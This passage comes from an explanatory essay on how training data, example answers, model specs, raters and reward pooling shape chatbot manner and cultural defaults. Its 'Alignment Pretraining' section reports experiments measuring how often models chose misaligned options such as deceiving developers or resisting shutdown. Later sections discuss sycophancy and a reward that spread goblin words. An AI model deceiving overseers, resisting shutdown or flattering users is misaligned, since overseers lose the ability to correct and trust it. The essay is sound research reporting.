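Even the models built in China and Japan appear to have learned mostly from English, though the exact percentages may be off. Takase and Honda checked the method against Llama 2, whose developers had published the real figures, and found a rank correlation of about 0.8. This shows that the method puts languages in roughly the right order, but not that it estimates their shares accurately.

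Part of the imbalance comes from the web. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of Common Crawl pages with its share of the world's speakers. English has 42.1% of the pages and 18.5% of the speakers, while Chinese has 5.6% and 14.3%, and Arabic has 0.7% and 4.1%. The web itself may be less English than Common Crawl. OBDILCI, a group that studies linguistic diversity online, estimates that 20% to 27% of web pages are in English, although W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026) puts English at 49.5% of websites.

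Developers then widen the imbalance. Most of the pretraining text for *Olmo 3* comes from Common Crawl, and its pipeline uses a language classifier to discard pages that don't look English enough. The model therefore loses whatever it could have learned about manners from the discarded Korean or Persian pages.

The volume of text in a language affects what a model knows about the culture. On one set of questions about Japan, the 3-billion-parameter Sarashina2.2 scored 52.0, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 scored 26.8. Takase and Honda estimate that Sarashina2.2 had seen about 16 times as much Japanese text. Across the models they tested, scores on Japanese culture rose with the amount of computing used to train on Japanese text. Knowing facts about Japan is different from having Japanese manners, but a model can hardly follow a politeness rule it has rarely seen.

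### Which English

Many countries use English, so a corpus's share of English doesn't show how American it is. In *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?*, Nayeem and Rafiei (2026) counted American and British variants from 1,813 pairs, including spelling and vocabulary differences, in six pretraining corpora. American forms were more common in all six, and made up 75% of the spelling variants and 67% of the vocabulary variants in a large sample of Common Crawl.

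The models accordingly tend to write in American English. Nayeem and Rafiei asked them for answers in "English", without specifying a variety, and used a classifier that is right about 93% of the time to identify the variety. It labelled as American 79% of GPT-4o's encyclopedic answers, 75% of those from China's DeepSeek-V3 and 74% of those from Falcon3, made in the United Arab Emirates. Asking for British English lowered GPT-4o's figure to 45%.

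Later training also contributes to this. American forms made up 76% of the variants in 21 public datasets for later training stages, and 80% in the preference data among them. In all five model families where the researchers could compare a base model with its tuned version, the tuned version assigned British forms a lower probability, relative to American ones, than the base model did.

This is the best evidence on whose English the models learn, but it is about wording. A writer in Manila may spell "color" the American way and still follow Filipino rules about modesty. The evidence on content is more mixed. *Metaphors We Compute By* (2026) compared the metaphors models wrote when no culture was specified with those they wrote for particular cultures. For time, death and freedom, the metaphors written without a specified culture were closer to the American ones than to those of at least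 some other cultures. But no culture was consistently the default across all the themes.

### English inside the model

A model trained mostly on English might carry English habits into other languages. Researchers have looked for this with the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state into words partway through its calculation, as if the model had stopped there. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024) applied it to Llama 2 and found that the middle layers pointed to the English word before later layers produced the word in the right language.

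Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, found the same for sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, mainly for words that carry much of the meaning. They also tried steering, adding a set of numbers to the model's internal state to push its output in some direction. Steering worked better when they derived those numbers from English text than from text in the language of the conversation. This is stronger evidence than the lens alone, because steering changes what the model writes.

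*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) sets out two ways to read these results. The model may in effect translate a question into English, work on it and translate the answer back. Or it may work with concepts that belong to no language but lie closer to English, because most of its training examples were in English. *Do Llamas Work in English?* leans towards the second reading. Either could affect the model's manner. If it chooses to praise the user by drawing on concepts shaped by English text, it could produce a very American compliment in fluent Korean.

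The training mix seems to determine which language plays this role. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024) found that LLM-jp, a model trained on a lot of Japanese text, relied mainly on Japanese internally when working in Japanese. *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites other evidence against a simple English bias, from 2025 work in which models developed shared representations that hardly depended on the language mix. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) questions whether different methods for detecting a hidden language agree about the same internal states.

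Culture may be a special case. *Language over Content* (2025) traced the internal paths models use to answer questions about different countries. The paths overlapped more for questions in similar languages about different cultures than for questions in different languages about the same culture. Much of what a model has learned about a culture may therefore be tied to the language of the question. That would fit the taarof results, where GPT-4o did far better with Persian prompts.

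English does have some influence on the text models write in other languages. *I play of the cello* (2026) reviews studies in which models overused English-like vocabulary and sentence structure. None of this work on internal representations measured whether models also overuse English-like compliments.

### Pretraining the same model on different text

The most convincing test would be to pretrain several models from scratch, identical except for the culture their text came from, but this is expensive. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to study a different question, and each model took about 20,000 hours on a top-end Nvidia chip.

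They wanted to know whether reading about badly behaved AI makes a model behave badly. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the text about AI. One model had ordinary web text, and another had the same text with most discussion of AI removed. Two more had ordinary text plus about 1% of artificial documents, which described AI systems behaving either badly or well when the stakes were high. The researchers then gave each model scenarios with two options, one of which was misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or resisting shutdown. Afterwards they put all the models through the same example answers and preference training, and tested them again:

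| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices by the base model | Misaligned choices by the finished assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 28% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 21% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 9% |

The last row shows that later training does not always remove the effects of pretraining, and the third row shows that it can reverse them. The model pretrained on the most text about bad AI chose misaligned options more often than the ordinary model before assistant training and less often after it. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may have made it easier to train away.

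They also gave the base models a personality test called TRAIT, which describes a situation and offers four responses, two high in the trait being tested and two low. The models' Big Five scores barely differed. There were some differences on the "dark triad" of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The model trained on text about well-behaved AI scored lower on Machiavellianism and psychopathy than the model trained on ordinary text.

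Pretraining text may still influence traits such as agreeableness or extraversion. The added documents made up only about 1% of the text, and they were about deception and power, not how to greet people or how much to praise them. Tice and colleagues conclude that documents like these have a fairly narrow effect on personality. There is one hint of a broader influence. The prompts told each model that it was an AI, and the model trained on little text about AI gave Big Five answers closer to random choice. Some of a base model's idea of how an AI comes across may therefore come from what people have written about AI.

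Other kinds of text might shift the Big Five more. *Experiences Build Characters* (2026) proposes that text full of commands, such as technical manuals, makes a model more assertive and so more extraverted on personality tests, while text with a rich vocabulary raises openness. Tice and colleagues also tried 5,219 public-domain stories that they rewrote to include a kindly AI, such as a cheerful and loyal companion for Huckleberry Finn. On the misalignment scenarios, the stories helped much less than the dry documents about specific dilemmas, possibly because most of a story is about other things.

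## Example answers and written descriptions of character

A base model can continue a sermon, a quarrel or a recipe, each in a different voice. Supervised fine-tuning teaches it to use one voice most of the time. Nobody compares answers at this stage, so the model copies the manner of whoever wrote the example replies.

### How imitation sets a manner

Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 example replies to people who share a draft open with praise. Write p for the probability that the model opens with praise. For each example, the training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what the writer actually did. The average penalty for the opening is therefore

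penalty = −0.6 × ln(p) − 0.4 × ln(1 − p)

The penalty is 1.42 at p = 0.1 and 0.98 at p = 0.9. It is lowest, at 0.67, when p = 0.6, so the model does best by praising as often as the writers did. Real training doesn't reach a perfect fit, but it always moves the model towards the writers' frequencies. The penalty doesn't depend on whether anybody likes the praise.

Habits learned at this stage also have an advantage in later training, just as phrases from web text do. If the example answers had already made warmth common, the finished assistant would be very warm, and most of that warmth would seem to come from the raters.

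The impression an assistant model learns to make depends heavily on who writes its example answers. People wrote most of InstructGPT's examples in 2022, while other models generated most of Tülu 3's. A person's answers reflect her own habits of greeting and encouragement, and a model's reflect its training, including the tastes of raters another company may have hired years earlier.

### One model at three points in training

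Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, measured the effect of each stage with TRAIT, the test of everyday situations that Tice and colleagues later used on their base models. They tested Llama 2 7B after pretraining only, then a version trained on a set of example answers called Tulu2Mix, then the same version after direct preference optimisation on a dataset called UltraFeedback. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the table shows how many points each stage added or removed:

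| Trait | After example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | +22.9 | +0.6 |
| Conscientiousness | +10.4 | −0.8 |
| Extraversion | −22.9 | +1.6 |
| Neuroticism | −16.5 | +2.7 |
| Openness | −8.2 | −0.1 |
| Machiavellianism | −35.4 | +0.6 |
| Narcissism | −37.7 | +0.2 |
| Psychopathy | −49.8 | −1.4 |

Nearly all of the change happened during training on the example answers, which made the model much more agreeable and much less extraverted. Preference training then changed no trait by more than 2.7 points.

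To find out why, Lee and colleagues trained a classifier on TRAIT's own questions and used it to label the training data as high or low in each trait. UltraFeedback was almost perfectly balanced on all eight traits. Tulu2Mix was unbalanced, and for seven of the eight traits it leaned in the same direction as the change in the model's score.

The sizes match much less well. Tulu2Mix was by far the most lopsided on openness, with an index of −31.1, yet openness fell by only 8.2 points, while psychopathy, with an index of −0.3, fell by 49.8. The label counts may therefore predict the direction of a trait's change, but not its size. Lee and colleagues didn't retrain the model on a different mix of examples, which would have been a much stronger test.

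The small effect of preference training may be specific to this dataset. In Olmo 3, the preference stage nearly tripled how often the model gave in to a user's objection, a change that a multiple-choice personality test could miss. The comparison is good evidence that example answers can set most of a model's profile before any rater expresses a preference. But it covers only one small model from 2023, and it doesn't identify the people or models that wrote the example answers.

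### A different test with the opposite result

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Better Angels of Machine Personality*, compared 11 base models with their assistant versions and found that most assistants were *more* extraverted. They used the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people along four pairs of opposites, including extraversion and introversion. Every model took the test 30 times in Chinese, with each question's two options shuffled each time.

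Extraversion rose in eight of the 11 pairs. If each pair were equally likely to go up or down, eight or more would rise about 11% of the time, so the count alone isn't strong evidence. The individual runs were also unstable. Agreement between runs with different option orders ranged from 0.06 to 0.49 depending on the model, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Averaging 30 runs removes much of this instability, but it can't show that the questions measure anything about how a model treats users.

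The two tests also cover different things. In one of TRAIT's extraversion items, someone who takes walks to think says that bringing friends makes the walks sociable but no longer restful, and asks for advice. The options are to start walking alone, keep the social walks, take up a quiet solitary hobby, or invite a new friend to a mindfulness class. Walking alone counts as introverted, but it is also the obvious advice for someone who has said that walking with friends isn't restful. An assistant that has learned to listen to the user will look introverted on an item like this, whatever its own tone.

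The Myers-Briggs questions are about the respondent. A model can describe itself as sociable and still tell a tired user to go for a walk alone. The 22.9-point fall is therefore better evidence about the model's advice than about whether it sounds outgoing.

Randomness could add to the conflict, because a base model that picks options partly by chance will score near 50 on either test. In Lee and colleagues' study, the base models averaged 46.9 for extraversion and the assistants, not all of which were built on those base models, averaged 32.8. In Zhang and colleagues' study, most models scored above 50% on extraversion both before and after assistant training. If training mainly teaches a model to choose consistently, its score will move away from 50 towards whichever answer assistants favour on that test. The score could then fall on TRAIT and rise on Myers-Briggs without any change in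 how outgoing the model's replies sound.

The models themselves may also have differed. The version of Llama 2 in the three-point comparison learned from one set of examples, while the 11 pairs came from many developers who used their own examples. One study tested in English and the other in Chinese. Giving both tests to the same models in both languages would separate these explanations, but neither team did that.

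The studies disagree about openness as well as extraversion. After training on example answers, models scored lower in openness on TRAIT, but Han and colleagues found higher openness in assistants than in base models on a standard questionnaire. They found no significant difference in extraversion. Both studies found higher agreeableness, so that conclusion is safer.

Counting what models write avoids some of these problems. In *MTI*, Jeong (2026) measured what he calls sociality, the effort a model puts into its relationship with the user without being asked. He scored it mostly by counting keywords and social phrases in the model's replies. The base version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.12 and the assistant version 0.14, while three other measures of its behaviour changed a lot. Jeong suggests that pretraining may determine sociality, but calls this a hypothesis because it rests on one pair of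 models. Llama 3.1 is also an odd case for judging how much warmth training can add, because even its assistant version scored low compared with EXAONE 3.5 (0.33) and Qwen3 (0.38).

### What developers ask for in writing

Leading developers also describe in writing how their models should behave. These documents affect a model only through training. Anthropic says in *Claude’s Constitution* that the text "plays a crucial role in our training process" and that other guidance should be consistent with it. OpenAI said in its *Model Spec* (2025) that it was training its models to align with the document's principles.

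The January 2026 text of *Claude's Constitution* is mostly about character. Anthropic's short summary is that Claude should be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world", much as a person can have good values and also be extremely good at their job. Anthropic also thinks it may be desirable to encourage "certain human-like qualities". Claude models contributed to the constitution alongside people at Anthropic and elsewhere, so some of the standard for future models may come from the taste of earlier ones.

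OpenAI used to be more specific about its models' manner. *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, its announcement of the February 2025 version, described the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". This clearly shows that OpenAI intended ChatGPT to be friendly, but it doesn't prove that the Model Spec made it so.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI replaced much of this. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces a version built around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The new version drops most of the detailed style rules. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), OpenAI explains in the changelog that style should depend more on users' preferences.

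Warmth is no longer a main instruction. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises "care" as attending to the circumstances of the people affected, following relevant social and professional norms, and doing work that people can rely on. A rather cold assistant could do all of that. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) reports that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear. This rules out insincere compliments but doesn't settle how often to give sincere ones, and Japanese and American habits differ on that.

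In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects to the cuts, pointing out that the material OpenAI retired as style guidance included "kindness", "love humanity" and "be curious". He argues that loving humanity is not a style. He has a point about the label, but kindness and style are hard for a user to separate because a chatbot's kindness consists largely of wording. One reader may see kindness in "Great work!" and another in a correction that spares them embarrassment.

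### What the wording leaves open

The new Spec gives a model some basis for adapting to culture. The model should pay attention to relevant social norms, and a new section explains how it should use earlier conversations and memories to judge what a user wants. If a user always cuts the compliments from drafts, the model might eventually include fewer of them.

But somebody still has to decide which norms are relevant. Suppose an Iranian engineer living in Toronto writes to ChatGPT in English and declines its offer to rewrite a letter. Iranian manners might call for a second offer, while Canadian office manners might call for dropping the subject, and neither was made for software. The phrase "relevant social norms" doesn't specify which to follow. Similarly, an honest, thoughtful and caring assistant could give either the cheerful or the deferential reply to the grant applicant in the earlier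 example.

Leaving style to users' preferences also doesn't settle how the assistant should open its first reply to a new user who hasn't expressed any. If no written rule covers the opening, it will depend on what the example answers and ratings made likely. Deleting the word "warm" from a document may therefore change little, at least while the training data still contain the warm replies that its earlier versions encouraged.

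Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour might not always reflect the constitution, and OpenAI says that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests that OpenAI uses to measure the gap. Transcripts are better evidence of an assistant's manner than these documents, which are good evidence of what the companies want.

### When a model applies the written rule

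Written descriptions also let developers use fewer human ratings, because a judge model can read a rule and an answer and decide whether the answer complies. *SpecEval* (2025) uses this method to test models against their developers' published rules. In one case, GPT-4.1 broke a rule to be "rationally optimistic" by making unrealistic guarantees, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied by giving balanced encouragement.

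This is a test of finished models, but a developer can use the same arrangement in training by turning the judge's verdicts into rewards or preference pairs. People still write the rule and may check a sample of the verdicts, but the judge model makes the thousands of decisions about where encouragement becomes an unrealistic guarantee. Those decisions depend on the judge's own training, so in practice a rule requiring care requires whatever the judge classifies as care. If the judge was trained mostly on American English, it may identify American forms of care most easily, although none of these sources tested that.

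Replacing raters with a judge can also remove disagreement from the data. In the earlier example, 73% of raters preferred the warm reply. If the starting model writes that reply 10% of the time, tuning on the raters' choices with β = 1 raises the rate to 23%. A judge that applies the rule the same way nearly every time might pick the warm reply in 99% of comparisons. The odds are then 99 to 1, and the same tuning raises the rate to 92%. The result no longer reflects the 27% of raters who preferred the blunt reply, even though the rule and the judge agree with the majority.

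These numbers are hypothetical. A developer could restore some of the disagreement by using several judges or asking each to answer as a different kind of reader, but a judge told to imagine Korean users would still be guessing at their taste.

### A habit that came from a product feature

A developer can also give an assistant a manner by accident. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins so often in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. The company saw a bigger increase with GPT-5.4 and started looking for the cause.

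ChatGPT let users choose among personalities, including one called Nerdy, whose instructions described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times that of the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions explain only part of this. OpenAI had also trained its models with a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When OpenAI compared answers to the same task, the reward scored those with creature words higher than those without in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. Nobody had decided to favour goblins, but the reward was for playfulness, and mentioning them evidently counted as playful.

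OpenAI gave the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but as training went on, creature words also became more common without them, by nearly the same proportion. For example, if mentions doubled from 100 to 200 per 10,000 replies with the instructions, they might rise from one to nearly two per 10,000 without them. This is the pattern to expect if the model had learned a general tendency to use the words more (in the tuning formula, one multiplier that applied whatever the instructions) instead of a habit tied to one personality.

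The habit of mentioning creatures probably persisted through imitation. Developers reuse answers that a model writes during reinforcement learning as example answers for later training, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the example answers for GPT-5.5. It also found too many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did, and OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them in Codex, its coding tool. A manner can therefore persist in a later model after the developer drops the feature that produced it.

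OpenAI is describing its own mistake, and it doesn't report rerunning the training without the Nerdy reward. Blank and colleagues had that kind of evidence because they swapped the labels on Olmo 3's preference pairs. Still, the higher reward for mentions of creatures, the concentration of those mentions in one personality and the matching rise outside it all fit OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI also had training records that outside researchers usually lack.

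OpenAI's decision to offer a playful personality explains why mentions of goblins, trolls and ogres jumped between one model and the next. A researcher who had only GPT-5.5's answers might have looked for a cultural explanation instead. These creatures come largely from European folklore, and a model trained mostly on English text will know more about them than about Japanese *yōkai*. Culture therefore helps explain why they were available to the model, but not why mentions of them increased.

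Goblins were easy to notice because hardly anyone expects them in an answer about software. If the reward had favoured compliments instead, the models would have praised people more, and observers could easily have mistaken this for American manners learned from the web or from American raters.

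## Who rates the answers, and how ratings become one reward

If raters prefer effusive answers, training makes the assistant more effusive. Whether its manner becomes American also depends on where the raters come from, what the developer told them to look for, which answers they could choose between, and how the developer combined their choices. Companies publish little about this, so most of the evidence comes from public datasets and experiments.

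### Rater pools that outsiders can examine

To train InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, 22% said they were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, which makes it harder to attribute the cheerfulness of early assistants to American raters. Nationality may also have mattered less than hiring, because OpenAI screened applicants partly by how closely their rankings matched its own researchers' rankings.

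Anthropic's public dataset from the same year, HH-RLHF, came from an even narrower group relative to its size. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) reports that 28 of its 115 raters supplied most of the choices. If a dozen of those people shared a taste, it could show up clearly in a model trained on the data.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, sought a wider range of people. In late 2023 they recruited 1,500 English speakers, born in 75 countries, through the crowdworking site Prolific. Two samples roughly matched the British and American censuses on age, ethnicity and gender, and the researchers set up 33 smaller national studies to cover the rest of the world. The participants chatted with 21 models and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The pool still leans White, Western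 and educated. Everyone in it also speaks English and does online piecework, so the Brazilian participants, for example, are not typical of Brazil's population.

Zhang and colleagues then built a dataset called Community Alignment, with 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They paid the raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education, while PRISM paid £9.

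| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Choices traceable to individual raters | No | Yes | Yes |

Outsiders know far less about the raters behind the commercial assistants of 2026. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that even the preference data available to researchers don't reliably identify the rater and rarely record workload, breaks or what else the rater had been reading that day. The data usually show the prompt, the answers, the choice and often the time.

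The public generally can't see the choices raters made for a commercial assistant, or find out where the raters live, what languages they work in, how the company screened them or what guidelines they followed. Someone who says that American raters gave a current assistant its manner is therefore guessing.

### A rater's taste and a rater's instructions

A rater who picks the warm answer may like warmth, or may be following a guideline that favours it. The recorded choice looks the same either way. Suppose both influences simply add up:

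rater's reward gap = own taste + push from the instructions

Suppose half the raters prefer the warm answer by 1 point and half prefer the restrained one by 1 point. Without instructions, the first half choose the warm answer 73% of the time and the second half 27%, so the pool splits evenly. If a guideline to favour friendly answers then adds 1 point to the warm answer for every rater, the two halves choose it 88% and 50% of the time, and the pool chooses it 69% of the time. The raters' opposite tastes cancel out, but the guideline's effect doesn't, because it moves every rater in the same direction. In a pool like this, whoever wrote the guideline sets the standard, even if the raters come from many countries.

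The public datasets gave raters different tasks. HH-RLHF asked crowdworkers to choose the more helpful answer as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, collects votes from people asking their own questions. PRISM deliberately gave raters no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so it is the best of these sources for studying their own tastes.

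Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured how far the raters in three of these datasets favoured agreement. They took conversations in which the user had made some claim and had a model grade each answer on a seven-step scale, from strongly challenging the user to explicitly validating them. Its judgements of whether an answer agreed inappropriately matched human ones about 92% of the time. They then checked whether the preferred answer was the more agreeable one. The last column below leaves out the ties:

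| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | More agreeable, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Raters lean slightly towards answers that agree with the user, and some of that lean is sensible because users are often right. The lean is more worrying when the user is wrong. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, while raters in Community Alignment favoured the less agreeable answer by 2.3 points.

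Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the rating task explains part of the contrast. Visitors to Chatbot Arena pick whatever they like, whereas Community Alignment raters may consider the values involved more carefully. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their raters, languages, topics and sources of answers, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the instructions. The small lean in Community Alignment shouldn't be attributed to non-Western taste either, since three of its five countries are the United States, France and Italy.

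A second experiment by the same team isolated the effect of instructions much better, though its judge was a model. The researchers searched 3,602 values for 20 that seemed likely to make a judge favour flattering answers, such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained copies of a small Llama model, each with a judge whose scoring guide emphasised or played down one of these values. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with the emphasised guides agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than those trained with the played-down guides. Emphasising values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

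The effect is modest, and the researchers had searched for values that would produce it. But they changed only the wording of the guide, and all 20 values sound like things a well-meaning developer would ask for.

Instructions never entirely remove the influence of raters' tastes, because raters have to interpret them. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026), which argues that ratings may not record real preferences, gives the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each rater can apply their own meaning consistently, so checking whether they rate the same answer the same way twice won't reveal the problem. If the meaning varies with culture, raters in two countries could follow the same guideline faithfully and still train models to have different manners.

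### Raters can only reward what they see

Raters usually choose from two to four model-written answers. If all of them open with a compliment, a rater who dislikes compliments can't express that through their choice.

Zhang and colleagues found this problem with values. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 15,000 people for them, a nationally representative sample of 3,000 from each of the five countries. Participants saw everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast or tips for public speaking, and chose among four short answers, three of which the researchers had selected to express different values. Some of the contrasts were between traditional values (religion, family, authority) and secular ones, and others were between concern for security and concern for self-expression.

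People within each country differed widely in what they chose. The two value dimensions come from research on how national cultures differ, yet they explained little of the difference between countries. The researchers suspect that everyday requests don't bring out the differences that questions about God or abortion do.

The 21 models they tested were much more alike. In English, all of them leaned towards secular and self-expressive answers, a combination that matched only 41% of the participants' preferences. When a model gave four answers to the same request, on average only 15% of such sets included even one traditional answer. Suppose someone writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." A religious user might want to hear about the comfort of faith, but if all four answers say that healing takes time, a rater can't express that preference by choosing among them.

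The researchers then tried to train models towards each set of values, using a judge model to pick the preferred answers. With ordinary candidates, the fine-tuned models beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance, even when the candidates came from 21 different models. When the researchers asked a single model for four answers that "represent diverse values", the win rate rose to between about 70% and 90%. The training method could learn the preferences, but the ordinary candidates hadn't included answers that expressed them.

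None of this measured warmth or praise, but the same reasoning applies to them. Assistants that share a cheerful manner will tend to produce cheerful candidate answers. If every candidate contains a compliment, a developer could hire thousands of raters in Osaka and still learn very little about Japanese taste in compliments.

### How pooling turns a majority into a rule

Most training recipes put all the raters' choices together and fit one reward to them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk write out the mathematics for a case in which stress changes how raters judge. The reward model learns from the average of the choice rates, weighted by how common each state is. The same formula works for two groups of people with different tastes:

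pooled rate = (share of group 1 × its rate) + (share of group 2 × its rate)

As a hypothetical example, suppose 70% of raters belong to a group that chooses the effusive answer 80% of the time. The other 30% belong to a group that chooses it only 30% of the time. The pooled rate is then

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65

The rule that turns choices into scores gives the effusive answer a reward ln(0.65 / 0.35), or 0.62 points, higher than the restrained one. That gap matches neither group's preferences, which would give 1.39 for the larger group and −0.85 for the smaller.

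Reinforcement learning then multiplies the gap by β, which sets how strongly training favors higher-reward answers. If β is 5 and the starting model writes both answers equally often, the odds of an effusive answer become exp(5 × 0.62), or about 22 to 1, so the finished assistant is effusive 96% of the time. If the developer had used only the smaller group's choices, the assistant would have been effusive about 1% of the time.

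Just over a third of all the choices favoured the restrained answer, yet users would see that answer in only one reply out of 25. Hiring more raters in the same proportions wouldn't help, because it would only measure the 65% more precisely. The table shows what happens when the proportions change:

| Share of raters in the group that likes effusive answers | Pooled choice rate | Effusive replies after tuning with β = 5 |
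|---|---|---|
| 0% | 30% | 1% |
| 30% | 45% | 27% |
| 40% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 55% | 73% |
| 70% | 65% | 96% |
| 100% | 80% | over 99% |

The assistant starts to favor effusive answers once about 40% of raters prefer them, because those raters are more consistent than the ones who prefer restraint. A minority can therefore outweigh a majority whose preference is milder. Raising the share from 30% to 70%, a fairly small change in whom the developer hires, takes the assistant from mostly restrained to almost always effusive.

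We can also calculate how often each group gets the reply it would have chosen. In the original example, the assistant's reply matches the larger group's choice 77% of the time and the smaller group's 32% of the time, which is worse than the 50% the smaller group would get from a coin flip. An assistant trained only on the smaller group's choices would match them 69% of the time.

Real training is messier than this example. Developers rarely publish a value that corresponds to β, answers vary in more than one way, and a model that was already reserved after pretraining would end up less effusive. But the example shows that a model's nearly uniform manner is no evidence that its raters were nearly uniform. It also shows why it matters whether a dataset records who made each choice. With only pooled choices, as in HH-RLHF, a developer can't tell whether the raters are two groups that disagree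 or one group that is undecided, and couldn't train the separate reward models that some researchers now propose for different countries.

PRISM has a real example of this problem, which shows that tastes also differ within a country. Kirk and colleagues calculated which model would most often be people's favourite in the American sample. That model was the top choice only 45% of the time, even though each person saw at most four models at once.

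### What reward models learn about style

A reward model rewards some features that its raters did not favor. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this for five features of style: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (here, flattery and excessive agreement). A sycophantic answer to a question about the benefits of exercise might begin, "You're absolutely right to ask about exercise!"

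It is hard to change an answer's style without changing anything else. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, then rewrite the result to remove that feature. Because both versions had been rewritten, any general effect of rewriting should roughly cancel out. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 such pairs, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with those of four open reward models and three general-purpose models acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

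The reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from coin-flipping. They did worst on vagueness and jargon, where they disagreed with people more than half the time, and best on lists, which people mostly liked too.

Sycophancy is the most relevant feature for an assistant's manner, and the two kinds of model differed on it. People chose the flattering version about 50% of the time, and the reward models, which had learned from preference data, chose it about as often. The general-purpose judges chose it roughly 75% to 85% of the time. So when a developer replaces raters with a judge model to save money, the assistant could become more flattering than human ratings would have made it. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may favor flattery less.

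The researchers also examined 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers was a list, people had chosen the list 65.5% of the time. By the usual formula, that corresponds to a 0.64-point difference in reward, so a reward model that has learned this preference will score the list higher whenever two answers are otherwise equal.

Across the five features, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected this by adding training pairs in which the exaggerated version lost, which reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%. The correction still targeted a single human majority, so it would bring a reward model closer to the typical judge in that pool, but not necessarily to anyone else.

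### Raters who disagree with themselves

The formulas assume that a rater has a preference to record. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt this. In their most telling example, which is about manners, one PRISM participant saw the same exchange three times. The user wrote "Hello" and the assistant answered "Hi there! How can I help you today?" The participant scored the answer 10, then 50, then 100.

The researchers take this as a sign that the rater had no real opinion about so routine a greeting. That may be right, but PRISM participants saw up to four answers side by side, so the same greeting could look dull next to a witty one and excellent next to a refusal. Either way, the scores are very weak evidence of how friendly a greeting should be. The example was not isolated. Among 683 pairs of closely similar exchanges, each pair rated by a single PRISM participant, 136 had scores that differed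 by at least 15 points on the 100-point scale.

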